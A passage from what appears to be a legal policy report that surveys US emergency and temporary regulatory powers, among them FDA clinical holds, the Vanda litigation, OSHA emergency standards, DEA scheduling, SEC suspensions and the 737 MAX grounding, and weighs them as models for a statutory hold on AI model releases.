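| Any trial not designed to be adequate and well controlled | Any ground above for Phases 1 to 3; interference with a better-designed trial; too little of the drug for both trials; strong signs that the drug does not work; a better alternative for the same patients; approval of the drug for the same use; a sponsor that is not diligently seeking approval; or a finding by the FDA Commissioner that the trial is not in the public interest |

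FDA uses these grounds for ordinary defects. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists examples such as a drug that would not stay chemically stable throughout the trial, animal studies too short to support the proposed dose or duration, and a plan to dose every participant at the same time when the drug could cause an unpredictable acute reaction. FDA can also use a hold when an investigator's misconduct endangers participants because, according to its guidance, other enforcement actions against the investigator may take too long to protect people in ongoing trials.

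Before it imposes a hold, FDA has to try to discuss the problem with the sponsor and resolve it, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. If the discussion fails, the director of the division reviewing the drug, or someone acting for the director, can order the hold by telephone. The official has to identify the studies the hold covers and briefly explain the reason for it. FDA must send the sponsor written reasons as soon as possible and within 30 days. FDA's *MAPP 6030.1* (2018), a staff manual, leaves the power to impose and lift holds with division directors, so a sponsor does not have to wait for a decision from the Commissioner.

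A complete clinical hold stops all the trials under an application, while a partial hold stops only some of them or part of one, such as dosing beyond a certain length of time. If a held trial has not begun, nobody may receive the drug. If it is already under way, the sponsor may not enroll anyone new, and patients taking the drug should stop unless FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

To resume the trial, the sponsor has to fix the deficiency or otherwise satisfy FDA that the trial can go ahead. Once the sponsor asks in writing to resume and answers every issue in the hold order, FDA has 30 calendar days to lift the hold or explain why it is keeping it. If FDA misses this deadline, the trial remains on hold because the regulation forbids the sponsor to proceed until FDA says it may, whereas before a hold the sponsor may proceed if FDA does not respond.

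A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can ask FDA to reconsider. Scientific disputes go first to the officials who reviewed the application, and the sponsor can request a meeting with them and their managers. It can bring its own consultants and suggest that FDA consult outside experts, though FDA does not have to. An ombudsman deals with procedural complaints such as unanswered inquiries. FDA tried a more formal appeals process in the 1980s but dropped it, partly because sponsors rarely used it successfully. The current process has no fixed deadline for a decision, and an appeal does not suspend the hold.

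The hold has no expiry date either. If every trial under an application stays on hold for a year, FDA may make the application inactive, after giving the sponsor 30 days to object. After five years of inactivity, FDA may move to terminate the application. Termination requires more procedure than a hold. FDA must normally propose it in writing, allow 30 days for a response, and offer a hearing if it rejects the response. FDA can terminate at once only if the trial presents an immediate and substantial danger to people's health, and must offer the hearing afterwards.

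The procedure gives a trial's sponsor more protection against a permanent termination than against a temporary hold. That is sensible as long as the hold is short, but a hold can last for years without becoming a termination. A statute that borrowed the procedure for a brief hold on an AI model would need to add an end date.

All of these figures match the regulations as they stood on June 16, 2026. FDA last amended section 312.42 in 2009.

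### How many trials FDA stops

FDA does not routinely announce its holds. Most public information about particular cases comes from the sponsors, according to *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*, an article in the pharmaceutical trade publication Pink Sheet. The best evidence on how often holds happen therefore comes from FDA staff, who can see every application, and from a records request by journalists.

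FDA staff reviewed all 1,410 initial applications that the agency's drug center received in fiscal year 2013. FDA had placed 125 of them, or 8.9 percent, on hold during the first 30 days. The most common reasons concerned the drug's chemistry and manufacturing, followed by the trial plan and then the animal toxicology. Hold rates were similar for rare and common diseases, and for companies and academic researchers. More than half of the applications on hold became active within a year. Some sponsors of the rest may have given up on the drug, so the study does not show how long FDA would have kept them waiting.

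Cancer drugs were put on hold at a similar rate. An FDA analysis of 956 products with applications submitted from 2014 to 2017 found that 75, just under 8 percent, went on hold. Two-thirds of these holds came before a Phase 1 trial started, usually because of questions about safety, doses, or who could take part. Awesome Capital's *Is FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer* (2024), a blog post, describes that analysis and the larger counts that The Wall Street Journal obtained through a Freedom of Information Act request.

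The Journal counted 747 holds in 2022, up from an average of 664 a year in 2017–2021 and 557 a year in 2011–2016. Bioprocess Online (2023) gives the same two averages but starts the earlier period in 2001, so the starting year is uncertain. These totals are several times higher than the 125 holds in the 2013 study, probably because that staff study left out holds on trials already under way and everything reviewed by FDA's center for vaccines, gene therapies and other biological products.

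Part of the increase reflects more research. Holds rose 66 percent from 2014 to 2021 while applications rose 43 percent, so the number of holds per application rose by about a sixth. FDA may have become stricter, or sponsors may have been testing riskier drugs, but the totals don't show which. Pink Sheet also reported that holds on drugs had reached a 12-year high while holds on gene and cell therapies had fallen.

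The most recent federal figures are estimates of paperwork, not counts of holds. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request* (2026), published in March, FDA estimated that sponsors make 232 submissions a year about holds and requested modifications for drugs, and 254 for biological products, each taking 284 hours, or about seven weeks for one full-time employee. FDA carried most of the notice's estimates over from earlier years, but they give a rough idea of how much work a sponsor must do to answer a hold, apart from the lost time.

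### Vanda's challenge to a partial hold

The most fully litigated recent hold concerns tradipitant, a drug made by Vanda Pharmaceuticals. In September 2016 Vanda applied to test it against gastroparesis, a chronic stomach disorder that causes nausea, vomiting and pain. Vanda had six months of toxicity data from rats and three months from dogs, and FDA let a four-week human trial proceed.

In April 2018 Vanda proposed to extend the trial by 12 months. FDA replied that it would first need a nine-month study in an animal other than a rodent. It accepted an eight-week extension instead, which brought the total to about three months. Vanda proposed 12 months twice more but refused to do the animal study, objecting on ethical grounds to research that required killing dogs. On December 19, 2018, after consulting an internal policy council, FDA imposed a partial hold that blocked the longer trial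 but still allowed Vanda to run short ones.

Vanda sued in federal district court in Washington on February 5, 2019, to overturn the hold. In its *Complaint to Set Aside Agency Action and for Declaratory Relief* (2019), it argued that FDA had given no adequate scientific basis for the hold and had treated a guidance document as a binding rule. The guidance, from an international panel, recommended nine-month studies. FDA had published it as nonbinding but wrote in the hold letter that such studies "are required".

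Just over a week later FDA asked the court to send the decision back so that the agency could address these problems. The court agreed in March, to "allow FDA to cure its mistakes". FDA reconsidered, kept the hold and wrote a much longer explanation. The agency now discussed signs of toxicity in Vanda's three-month dog studies, compared tradipitant with a similar drug called casopitant, and reviewed research showing that long animal studies can reveal harm that short ones miss.

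Vanda complained that these were new reasons invented for the lawsuit. In *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food and Drug Administration* (2020), the district court ruled for FDA. It allowed the responsible officials to expand on their original reasons after a remand, but not to substitute different ones. Slides and a memorandum from December 2018 showed that FDA was worried about the dog results before Vanda sued. EPA's improved argument failed in *Mack Trucks* because EPA offered it only in a lawyer's brief. A court can therefore uphold an agency's fast decision despite a thin first explanation, provided that the agency's files contain its real reasons and the court lets it explain them more fully.

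The court also rejected the argument that FDA had issued a rule without notice and comment. After the remand, FDA had justified the nine-month study on scientific grounds and cited its regulation, which requires "adequate information" from animal tests, as its legal authority. FDA's conclusion applied only to tradipitant and this trial. The court called that an informal adjudication and held that FDA could interpret a broad standard case by case.

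The court also rejected Vanda's argument about fairness. FDA had cited new studies in the remand decision without considering the contrary studies mentioned in Vanda's complaint or in a letter from the Humane Society. The court said that the statute lets FDA impose a hold at any time, as long as it specifies the basis, without first hearing any argument from the sponsor. Vanda could have sent its evidence to FDA with a request to lift the hold, and FDA would have had to answer within 30 days. Vanda had called that route "redundant and pointless", but this did not persuade the court.

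The court deferred almost completely to FDA on the science. It said its deference is "at the apex" when an agency makes judgments at the frontiers of science. It asked whether FDA's reading of the studies was reasonable, and left the choice between reasonable readings to FDA. An FDA official had written in 2005 that one tradipitant study showed no significant adverse effects, but the court did not think an old disagreement among staff undermined the agency's final position. FDA also did not have to prove that toxicity in dogs predicts toxicity in people, because Congress, in requiring animal tests, had already assumed that they are informative.

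In the commentary *Paw Shucks*, the food and drug lawyer Koblitz (2020) called the result "essentially guaranteed" and wondered what Vanda had hoped to gain. After a year of litigation, Vanda still needed the same study. The court's deference probably survives the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, since it concerned scientific judgment and not the meaning of a statute.

The hold soon affected other decisions. In 2021 Vanda asked FDA to give tradipitant fast-track status, which offers closer advice and quicker review for drugs that could meet an unmet medical need. FDA refused. It saw a need for long-term treatment of a chronic disease, and Vanda could not produce long-term data during the hold. FDA's internal checklist also included a recommendation against fast-track status if the supporting data came from trials on hold.

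Vanda sued again and lost again in *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. FDA* (2024), in which Senior Judge Edwards wrote for the D.C. Circuit that FDA could consider the hold. The statute requires the applicant to demonstrate the drug's potential, and a company that will not do the studies needed to lift a hold will find that harder to do. Vanda pointed out that FDA had let eight patients take tradipitant through expanded access, some for more than a year. The court answered that letting particular patients try a drug under a doctor's supervision did not mean FDA had judged its potential for everyone else.

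Edwards would not reconsider the hold itself, because Vanda had never appealed the 2020 ruling. Vanda argued that a 2022 law, the FDA Modernization Act 2.0, had since made the demand for animal tests unreasonable. Vanda had not raised this argument in the lower court, so the D.C. Circuit told the company to take it to FDA.

Part of the opinion could help a company facing a much shorter restriction. FDA had argued that the fast-track dispute was moot because Vanda had since filed a full application to sell the drug. Edwards disagreed, partly because FDA must decide fast-track requests within 60 days and was likely to assess another Vanda request the same way. The opinion cited a precedent under which agency actions lasting less than two years are too short to litigate fully. A court can therefore hear a challenge to a brief action even after it ends, if the same company will probably face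 the same action again.

By 2024 Vanda had sued the government many times, and FDA Law Blog's *Vanda Lay Litigation Industries, Inc* (2024) organized the cases in a table. On October 1, 2025, Vanda and FDA agreed to resolve some of their disputes. Fierce Pharma's *Vanda and the FDA make nice, agreeing to squash several disputes* reported that Vanda would drop two suits and pause other proceedings. According to Vanda Pharmaceuticals, one of the two suits challenged a partial hold on long-term studies of tradipitant. In return, FDA would quickly re-review the drug's use for motion sickness, where a separate partial hold limited one trial to 90 doses.

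The re-review was due on November 26, but FDA asked for an extension to December 5 because the drug center's leadership had changed, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals Provides Regulatory Update on Tradipitant for Motion Sickness*. FDA then lifted the motion-sickness hold. It accepted Vanda's position that motion sickness is a short-lived reaction and not a chronic condition, so people would take the drug only occasionally and a further six-month study was unnecessary. American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Lifts Partial Clinical Hold on Tradipitant for Motion Sickness* attributes the decision to the center's leaders, who reviewed the hold after Vanda used the formal dispute process. Vanda had not won this relief in court, where its case concerned a different disease, and it had several lawsuits to bargain with during the internal appeal.

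At the end of December, FDA approved tradipitant for motion sickness under the name Nereus. BioWorld's *Articles Tagged with "Vanda Pharmaceuticals Inc"* described it as the first new drug treatment for the condition in more than 40 years. On April 27, 2026, Vanda filed a new suit in the district court in Washington over a partial hold on long-term studies in patients with gastroparesis, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vanda Sues FDA Over Suspended Drug Study for Stomach Disorder* (2026). Vanda can now sell the drug for motion sickness, while FDA stops it from running a long trial for gastroparesis. Because Vanda cannot reopen the 2020 ruling, the new case will presumably depend on what FDA has decided since then.

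### Why the underlying ban matters

FDA won the 2020 case by showing only that Vanda had not supplied enough information to judge the risk of taking tradipitant for a year. It did not have to show that the drug was dangerous, because the law already prohibited Vanda from shipping an unapproved drug except for research that met FDA's conditions. A hold keeps the sponsor from using that exception.

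Under the drug law, uncertainty counts against the company, whereas in *Sorenson* uncertainty about the FCC's fund counted against the agency because it was changing the rules for companies already operating lawfully. The filing requirement also gives FDA 30 days' warning of each new drug's first trial, along with data that it would otherwise have to demand. The requirement may also weaken a sponsor's claim to a prior hearing, at least before the trial has begun. A sponsor that sues over a hold will later need the same agency's approval.

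Copying section 312.42 into an AI statute would not reproduce these advantages. Congress has not generally prohibited developers from releasing AI models without filing an application, so an agency would have no exemption to suspend. Those who want the government to vet AI models like drugs would need Congress to pass the ban and the filing requirement before it adds a procedure for holds.

A hold on an AI release would also serve a different purpose. FDA stops a trial to protect its participants, and the ban on selling unapproved drugs protects everyone else. The AI hold would protect the public while testing continued, so it would resemble the sales ban more than the clinical hold. It could still use the clinical hold's 30-day clock and its deadlines for giving reasons.

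Such a system also burdens companies whose products turn out to be acceptable. In fiscal year 2013, for every initial application that FDA's drug center put on hold, about ten others went through the same review and were free to proceed. FDA estimates that preparing a submission takes 300 hours. An AI filing requirement could take more or less work than that, depending on how many models it covered and how much testing developers already did, but most of the work would probably fall on developers whose models the government never stopped.

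## Other temporary emergency powers in US law, 1950 to 2020

A clinical hold is powerful because the law already bans unapproved drugs. Congress has also given agencies powers to act quickly against activities that are otherwise legal, such as running a factory, selling a newly invented chemical, trading a company's shares or flying a certified airliner. Each power comes from a statute with its own conditions and procedure, so the agency does not have to show good cause under the Administrative Procedure Act. It must instead meet the statute's conditions, which agencies have sometimes found harder.

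### Emergency standards for workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the Secretary of Labor to issue an emergency temporary standard if the Secretary finds that employees face "grave danger" from a harmful substance or a new hazard and that the standard is "necessary" to protect them. The Secretary acts through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Under section 6 of the Act, reprinted in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, the standard binds employers as soon as it is published in the Federal Register. It also serves as the proposal for a permanent standard, which the Secretary must issue within six months.

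Anyone the standard may harm has 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. A challenge does not suspend the standard unless the court orders a stay. The court must accept the Secretary's findings if "substantial evidence" supports them. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, treats this as a tougher test than arbitrary-and-capricious review.

OSHA issued two early emergency standards to protect farm workers from organophosphorus pesticides, but neither took effect, according to GAO's *Issuance of Emergency Temporary Standards on Organophosphorous Pesticides*. OSHA withdrew one in June 1973 because of objections. The Fifth Circuit struck down the revised version in *Florida Peach Growers Ass'n v. Department of Labor* (1974) for lack of substantial evidence that farm workers were in grave danger.

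The leading case concerns asbestos, whose danger was not disputed. On November 4, 1983, OSHA cut the permitted exposure from 2 fibers per cubic centimeter of air to 0.5. It estimated that six months under the new limit would save at least 80 lives among about 375,000 workers. Within two weeks, manufacturers of asbestos products asked the Fifth Circuit for an emergency stay, and the court granted it.

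Judge Jolly (1984), in *Asbestos Information Association/North America v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration*, then held the standard invalid. The court was willing to accept that 80 deaths would be a grave danger, but it did not trust OSHA's estimate. OSHA had attributed 57 of the 80 deaths to drywall construction, but its own exposure data indicated that about three-quarters of those workers were already exposed to less asbestos than the new limit allowed. Correcting for that reduced the total to about 40.

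OSHA had also extrapolated from studies of people exposed to asbestos over many years. Six months is one-ninetieth of the 45-year working life OSHA assumed, and the court thought that applying long-term data to such a short period magnified the uncertainty. The court did not reject such risk assessments in general, but it was more willing to trust one that had withstood public comment. OSHA first gave the court only the favorable outside expert reviews it said it had relied on, and produced the unfavorable ones after the court asked for them.

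Even if the estimate had been right, OSHA would have lost because it had not shown that the new limit was necessary. Most employers would have met the limit by giving workers respirators, which existing rules already required in many cases. OSHA's lawyer said the agency considered the respirator rule unenforceable in construction and demolition unless inspectors measured the air. The court replied that fear of losing an enforcement case hardly justified using OSHA's "most dramatic weapon".

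Jolly rejected the manufacturers' argument that there could be no emergency when OSHA had known about the danger for years and had no new data. He said that a long delay is evidence against an emergency but does not settle the question, because otherwise the agency's past failure to protect workers would stop it from ever protecting them quickly. This reasoning matters for other emergency powers, and it is more forgiving than some of the good-cause cases, such as the one the FAA lost after waiting two years.

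The opinion's notes list four other emergency standards that had failed, including the pesticide one, and three that had succeeded. At least two of the successful ones went unchallenged, including a 1974 standard on vinyl chloride that OSHA issued within weeks of learning that the chemical had killed workers. After the asbestos decision, OSHA did not issue another emergency standard until the COVID-19 pandemic.

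The asbestos court counted only the deaths that the standard would prevent during its six months. This suits a hazard like asbestos, which does its harm gradually. It would be a poor measure for a hold on an AI release, because publishing a model's weights could cause harm long after the six months.

### Temporary scheduling of drugs

The Controlled Substances Act sorts dangerous drugs into five schedules, with the harshest penalties for schedule I. In the early 1980s the government typically took 6 to 12 months to add a drug. Chemists took advantage of the delay by slightly altering a banned drug and selling the new version until the government added that too. In 1984 Congress let the Attorney General put a drug in schedule I temporarily when this is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Attorney General has delegated the decision to the Drug Enforcement Administration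 (DEA).

Temporary scheduling leaves out most of the checks on permanent scheduling. The DEA considers three factors instead of eight: the history and current pattern of abuse, its scope and significance, and the risk to public health. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can veto a permanent listing on scientific or medical grounds, but the DEA only has to notify the Secretary of a temporary one and consider any comments. The DEA must still publish its intention 30 days ahead, which gives sellers a month's warning.

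Under Title 21 of the U.S. Code, a temporary scheduling order lasts two years, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to one year while permanent scheduling is under way. Before 2012, an order lasted one year and could be extended by up to six months. The statute also provides that a temporary order "is not subject to judicial review".

That clause reached the Supreme Court after DEA agents found a working drug laboratory in the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby. They were making a stimulant called Euphoria, which was illegal only because of a temporary order issued in 1987. A jury convicted both, and they received prison sentences of 42 and 27 months, according to the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Touby*.

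The Toubys argued that Congress had given its power to define crimes to the Attorney General. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let an agency make rules only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), Justice O'Connor wrote for a unanimous Court that the "imminent hazard" test was clearly such a principle. The Toubys also argued that rules carrying criminal penalties required a more specific principle. The Court did not decide whether they did, because the required factors, the notice and the findings for schedule I were specific enough either way.

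They also argued that nobody could hold the Attorney General to the principle if courts could not review the order. O'Connor read the ban on review narrowly, as only postponing a challenge for up to 18 months, until the drug was permanently scheduled and ordinary review became available. In the meantime, a defendant could contest the temporary order at a criminal trial. Congress lengthened the limits in 2012, so the postponement can now last three years. A company that thinks a temporary order is unlawful may therefore have to either obey it for that long or risk prosecution to get a hearing.

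In 2015 Congress added another shortcut to the same section, for newly approved medicines with some potential for abuse. The Attorney General has 90 days to schedule such a drug through an interim final rule once the health secretary has recommended a schedule and approved the drug for sale. The U.S. Code makes that rule effective immediately "without requiring the Attorney General to demonstrate good cause". The public can then comment and request a hearing before the Attorney General issues a final rule. So Congress can authorize interim final rules on a particular subject and spare the agency litigation over good cause.

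### Suspending trading in a security

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, can suspend trading in a company's shares without notice if it believes the public interest and investor protection require it. In the 1970s the statute allowed a suspension "for a period not exceeding ten days".

The SEC treated the limit as applying to each order, and issued a new order whenever the old one ran out. In November 1973 it suspended trading in Canadian Javelin, which had allegedly put out misleading press releases, and kept renewing the suspension until January 1975. It suspended trading again that April because Canadian police were investigating possible manipulation of the stock. This time it issued 37 orders in a row, and trading did not resume for a year. Samuel Sloan, an investor who owned 13 shares, sued and argued the case without a lawyer.

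The Supreme Court ended the practice in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978). Justice Rehnquist wrote that ten days was the maximum for any single set of circumstances, however often the SEC reconsidered the need. Elsewhere in the same statute, Congress had required notice and a chance for a hearing before any longer restriction. The short suspension was meant to give the SEC time to prepare slower remedies, such as an injunction or a formal suspension of the stock's registration. If the SEC could renew the short suspension indefinitely, it would hardly need those remedies.

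The SEC pointed out that it had read the statute this way since 1944 and that a Senate committee had approved of the practice in 1963, but neither argument persuaded the Court. It called summary suspension "an awesome power" and expected Congress to say so clearly if it wanted the power to last longer. The Court also refused to dismiss the case as moot even though the last order had expired, applying the same principle that the D.C. Circuit applied to Vanda in 2024.

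All nine justices agreed on the result, but Justice Brennan thought the majority had understated the abuse. One suspension had lasted 13 years. The SEC's public notices normally gave no reason beyond a standard phrase about the public interest, and when it finally offered Sloan a hearing, it required a sworn statement explaining why conclusions it had not disclosed were wrong. Brennan thought the time limit would mean little unless the SEC also had to give its reasons. Justice Blackmun would have let the SEC renew a suspension occasionally in a real emergency, such as when ten days was too short to warn the public about a suspected manipulation.

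The decision left the SEC free to impose a second suspension if it discovered a second, unrelated scheme. An agency with a similar power over AI models might try to impose a second hold if its tests revealed a new problem near the end of the first. A court would then have to decide whether the new result was a separate danger or more evidence of the old one.

Congress has since rewritten the section, and the current version defines the SEC's emergency powers precisely. According to the U.S. Code, the SEC may suspend trading in one security for up to 10 business days. In a major market disturbance, it may also issue emergency orders lasting up to 10 business days and extend them if it finds that the emergency continues, for no more than 30 calendar days in total. These emergency orders are exempt from notice and comment, and the President can end them. The SEC may halt the whole market for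 up to 90 days, but only if the President tells it that he or she does not disapprove.

Congress also barred courts from staying one of these orders until a panel of judges has held a hearing and found the order unlawful or arbitrary. Ordinarily a judge can grant a stay because the challenger will probably win and would suffer irreparable harm by waiting. Here the challenger practically has to win the case before getting a stay, which is close to impossible in ten days.

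A person harmed by a suspension can also ask the SEC to lift it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Summary suspensions pursuant to Exchange Act Section 12(k)(1)(A)* still requires a sworn petition that states the facts in detail. The SEC can hold a hearing, ask for more written material or decide based on the information it already has, and the rule sets no deadline for its decision.

### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

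The FAA's emergency power has no time limit. The U.S. Code allows the agency's Administrator to issue orders "with or without notice" and without the usual procedures when the Administrator believes an air safety emergency requires immediate action. The FAA must immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency and give that proceeding priority when practicable.

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) reports that the FAA at first defended the aircraft while regulators in dozens of countries, including Canada and those in the European Union, grounded it. The FAA grounded it three days after the second crash.

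The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), an order about two pages long, grounded both models after new evidence from the wreckage and satellite tracking showed similarities between two crashes. The FAA wanted to investigate "the possibility of a shared cause", and the order did not find that the aircraft was defective. Planes already in the air could finish their flights but not take off again. The order still allowed flights without passengers for storage, repairs and testing, so Boeing could work on a solution during the ban. Airlines had 60 days to petition a federal appeals court for review.

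The order was to last until the FAA rescinded or changed it, which took 20 months. The FAA did not propose the corrective work until August 6, 2020, almost 17 months into the grounding. It took comments on the proposal, which it had not done for the emergency order, then approved Boeing's revised design on November 17 and made the work a permanent requirement in a final rule the next day. *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) rescinded the grounding but required owners of existing American planes to complete the work before flying them again.

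An end date would have helped little here. After ten days, or even six months, the FAA would have had to renew the ban or let airlines fly passengers in planes that Boeing had not fixed. The SEC can publish what it knows about a company and let investors decide for themselves, as the Supreme Court pointed out in *Sloan*, but a warning does not make a plane safe. A short fixed limit fits a power to investigate better than a power to keep a dangerous product out of use until someone repairs it. Without a limit, however, only the duty to begin a proceeding and the possibility of a lawsuit push the agency to finish.

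Courts have given the FAA wide discretion in emergencies. In *Nevada Airlines v. Bond* (1980), the Ninth Circuit upheld the emergency revocation of a small airline's operating certificate under a related provision. The evidence in the 737 MAX case was stronger than in most, because two similar crashes less than five months apart had killed 346 people.

### When the Constitution allows a hearing afterwards

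Congress can exempt an agency from the Administrative Procedure Act, but not from the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which normally requires a hearing before the government acts. The guarantee mainly protects people and companies that the government singles out. Since *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court has held that a government making a general rule does not have to hear everyone the rule affects. An emergency standard for all workplaces therefore raises less of a due process problem than an order against one company.

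The Supreme Court has long allowed the government to act before a hearing, especially to protect public health. *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) concerned Nutrilite, a food supplement that its distributor sold with a booklet of health claims. Federal officials had found probable cause to believe the booklet was misleading, and had started several seizures around the country without first hearing from the distributor. The Court upheld this because the distributor could defend itself in the court cases that followed the seizures, though it acknowledged that starting such cases can do great damage to a business. Officials did not claim that the supplement was dangerous, so *Ewing* applies well beyond emergencies that threaten lives.

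In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out the test that judges still use to decide how much procedure the government must provide, and when. They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the existing procedure and how much additional procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of extra hearings. George Eldridge lost his disability benefits before he had an in-person hearing. The Court found no due process violation, partly because the decision depended largely on doctors' written reports and partly because Eldridge would receive back pay if he won later.

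If a court applied this legal test to a hold on an AI model, the outcome would depend heavily on the quality of the government's evidence. An evaluation of the model that outsiders could repeat, with a clear pass mark, would carry less risk of error than an official's impression of what the model might do. The developer's loss could be harder to repair than Eldridge's, since a company that wins its case usually cannot recover lost sales from the government. Giving the developer a day or two to respond to the evaluation results would place little burden on the government if no release was imminent.

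In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court held that due process required a prompt hearing after a 15-day suspension. New York racing officials had suspended a harness-racing trainer, John Barchi, after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a full hearing, because the test gave it good reason to think he was at fault and it had an interest in honest racing. But New York law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, so Barchi could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it. By the same reasoning, a three-week hold would need a hearing within days, though a court might allow more time for a hold meant only to prevent harm, since Barchi's suspension was also a punishment.

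Two years later the Court approved a federal procedure with better deadlines. The surface mining law of 1977 lets inspectors close a strip mine on the spot if it creates an immediate danger to the public or threatens significant, imminent environmental harm. The mine operator can ask for temporary relief and must get an answer within five days. The closure order expires after 30 days unless the government has held an informal public hearing at or near the mine. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), the Court found these protections sufficient. Mine operators had shown that inspectors sometimes closed mines by mistake, but the Court said that some errors occur in any regulatory program and the question was whether the procedure could correct them fairly.

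The Supreme Court would probably have found that the SEC's old practice violated due process if it had needed to decide the question. The majority in *Sloan* decided the case on the statute alone, but Justice Brennan thought a one-year suspension without notice or a hearing so plainly violated due process that Congress could not have meant to allow it.

### The four powers compared

The table gives the current rules. Unlike under the mining law, an order under the four statutes does not end automatically if the agency fails to hold a hearing.

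| Power | Trigger | Duration | Renewal | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace emergency standard (Secretary of Labor) | Grave danger to employees, and a standard necessary to protect them | Until a permanent standard replaces it, with a six-month deadline | No provision for renewal | Petition to an appeals court within 60 days; no automatic stay |
| Temporary drug scheduling (Attorney General, through the DEA) | Imminent hazard to public safety, after 30 days' notice | Two years | One extension of up to a year while permanent scheduling is pending | No direct review; a defendant can contest the order at a criminal trial |
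| Suspension of trading in one security (SEC) | The SEC's opinion that the public interest and investor protection require it | 10 business days | Not on the same facts | Petition to an appeals court; no stay unless a panel finds the order unlawful or arbitrary |
| Aviation emergency order (FAA) | The Administrator's opinion that an air-safety emergency requires immediate action | No limit | Not needed | Petition to an appeals court within 60 days |

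## Pandemic rules and the Supreme Court, 2020 to 2022

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some agencies relied on the general good-cause exception and others on emergency powers of their own. On January 13, 2022, the Supreme Court ruled on an example of each. It allowed an interim final rule that required health workers to get vaccinated, and it blocked an emergency workplace standard that covered every employer with at least 100 employees. In a 2020 case about contraception, the Court had already made interim final rules easier to defend.

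### Comments taken afterwards

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires most health plans to cover preventive care for women at no extra charge, and federal officials decided in 2011 that this included contraception. They exempted churches and later let other religious nonprofits opt out by certifying to their insurer that they objected. The insurer then paid for contraception separately. The Little Sisters of the Poor, a Catholic order that cares for elderly people in poverty, objected that even the certificate would make them complicit in providing contraception.

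In October 2017, three federal departments issued two interim final rules that took effect immediately. One let any employer with a religious objection, even a publicly traded company, drop contraceptive coverage without notifying the government. The other extended the exemption to many employers with a moral objection. The departments claimed good cause and invited comments. Pennsylvania sued, and a federal court there blocked both rules before the end of the year.

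While that ruling was on appeal, the departments answered the comments and issued final rules to replace the interim ones. The changes were largely "non-substantial technical revisions", according to the history in *Pennsylvania v. Trump* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. The district court blocked the final rules too. In 2019 the Third Circuit agreed, partly because it saw no sign that the departments had kept an open mind about the comments.

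The Supreme Court reversed in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020). Justice Thomas, writing for five justices, compared the interim rules with section 553's list of what a notice of proposed rulemaking must contain. The interim rules cited the departments' legal authority and explained the departments' position in enough detail for the public to respond. The departments had titled the document "Interim Final Rules with Request for Comments" instead of "General Notice of Proposed Rulemaking", but the title did not matter. They had met the Act's requirements by giving notice, taking comments and then issuing final rules.

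Thomas rejected the open-mind test because the Act contains no such test, and courts may not invent procedural requirements for agencies. He added that even if the departments had needed to publish a separate proposal, omitting it was harmless because the public had fair notice of what they were planning. In a footnote, he wrote that the Court did not need to decide whether the departments had good cause in 2017.

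Appeals courts had treated late comments in several ways. Nielsen (2023) concluded in *Interim Final Rules and the APA* that the Supreme Court had adopted the most permissive approach.

The administrative law scholar Kristin Hickman criticized the decision the same day in the Notice & Comment blog post *Did Little Sisters of the Poor just gut APA rulemaking procedures?* Section 553 tells agencies to let people participate "after notice" and to adopt the rule "after consideration" of what they submit. Hickman thought this order mattered because officials become more committed to a rule as they work on it. She also thought they are less likely to change a rule once it is binding, and that people who expect this may not bother to comment. She knew of no empirical study on the point and relied on conversations with officials and regulated companies.

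Hickman also described how an agency could exploit the decision. It could issue a binding rule without good cause, invite comments and leave the rule in place indefinitely unless somebody sued. If somebody did, it could quickly issue a final rule that answered the comments and changed nothing, and courts would probably accept it. Under the stricter approaches, an agency that skipped the proposal without good cause had risked losing its final rule as well. Now it mostly risks losing the interim rule, and only if a court acts before the final one is ready, so it has less reason to seek public comment first.

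*The Good Cause Exemption* (2024), a draft report to the Administrative Conference (ACUS), similarly read the Court as suggesting that an agency need not even show good cause.

*Little Sisters* can also be read more narrowly. The Court upheld final rules, and in a footnote it left open whether the interim ones had been lawful. A challenger can therefore still attack an interim rule for lack of good cause before a final rule replaces it. The Congressional Research Service likewise describes *Little Sisters* as protecting, "to a considerable degree", the final rules that replace interim ones. In the 2022 case about health workers, the Court examined the agency's claim of good cause even though the agency had invited comments on the rule. It would hardly have needed to do so if inviting comments were enough.

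Nielsen shares much of Hickman's concern but argues that lower courts can still restrain agencies by enforcing the limits on good cause and requiring a reasoned explanation for the final rule. The narrower reading seems more faithful to the decision, given the footnote. But it does not remove Hickman's worry about incentives, because most interim rules are never challenged in court.

The contraception rules eventually failed for lack of a reasoned explanation. In 2020 Justice Kagan agreed that the departments could create exemptions, but thought these looked poorly reasoned. They exempted every employer that objected to covering contraception, even one that was content with the old certification process. In August 2025, nearly eight years after the departments issued the interim versions, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania vacated both final rules as arbitrary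 and capricious. It ruled for the government on notice and comment, as the Supreme Court's decision required.

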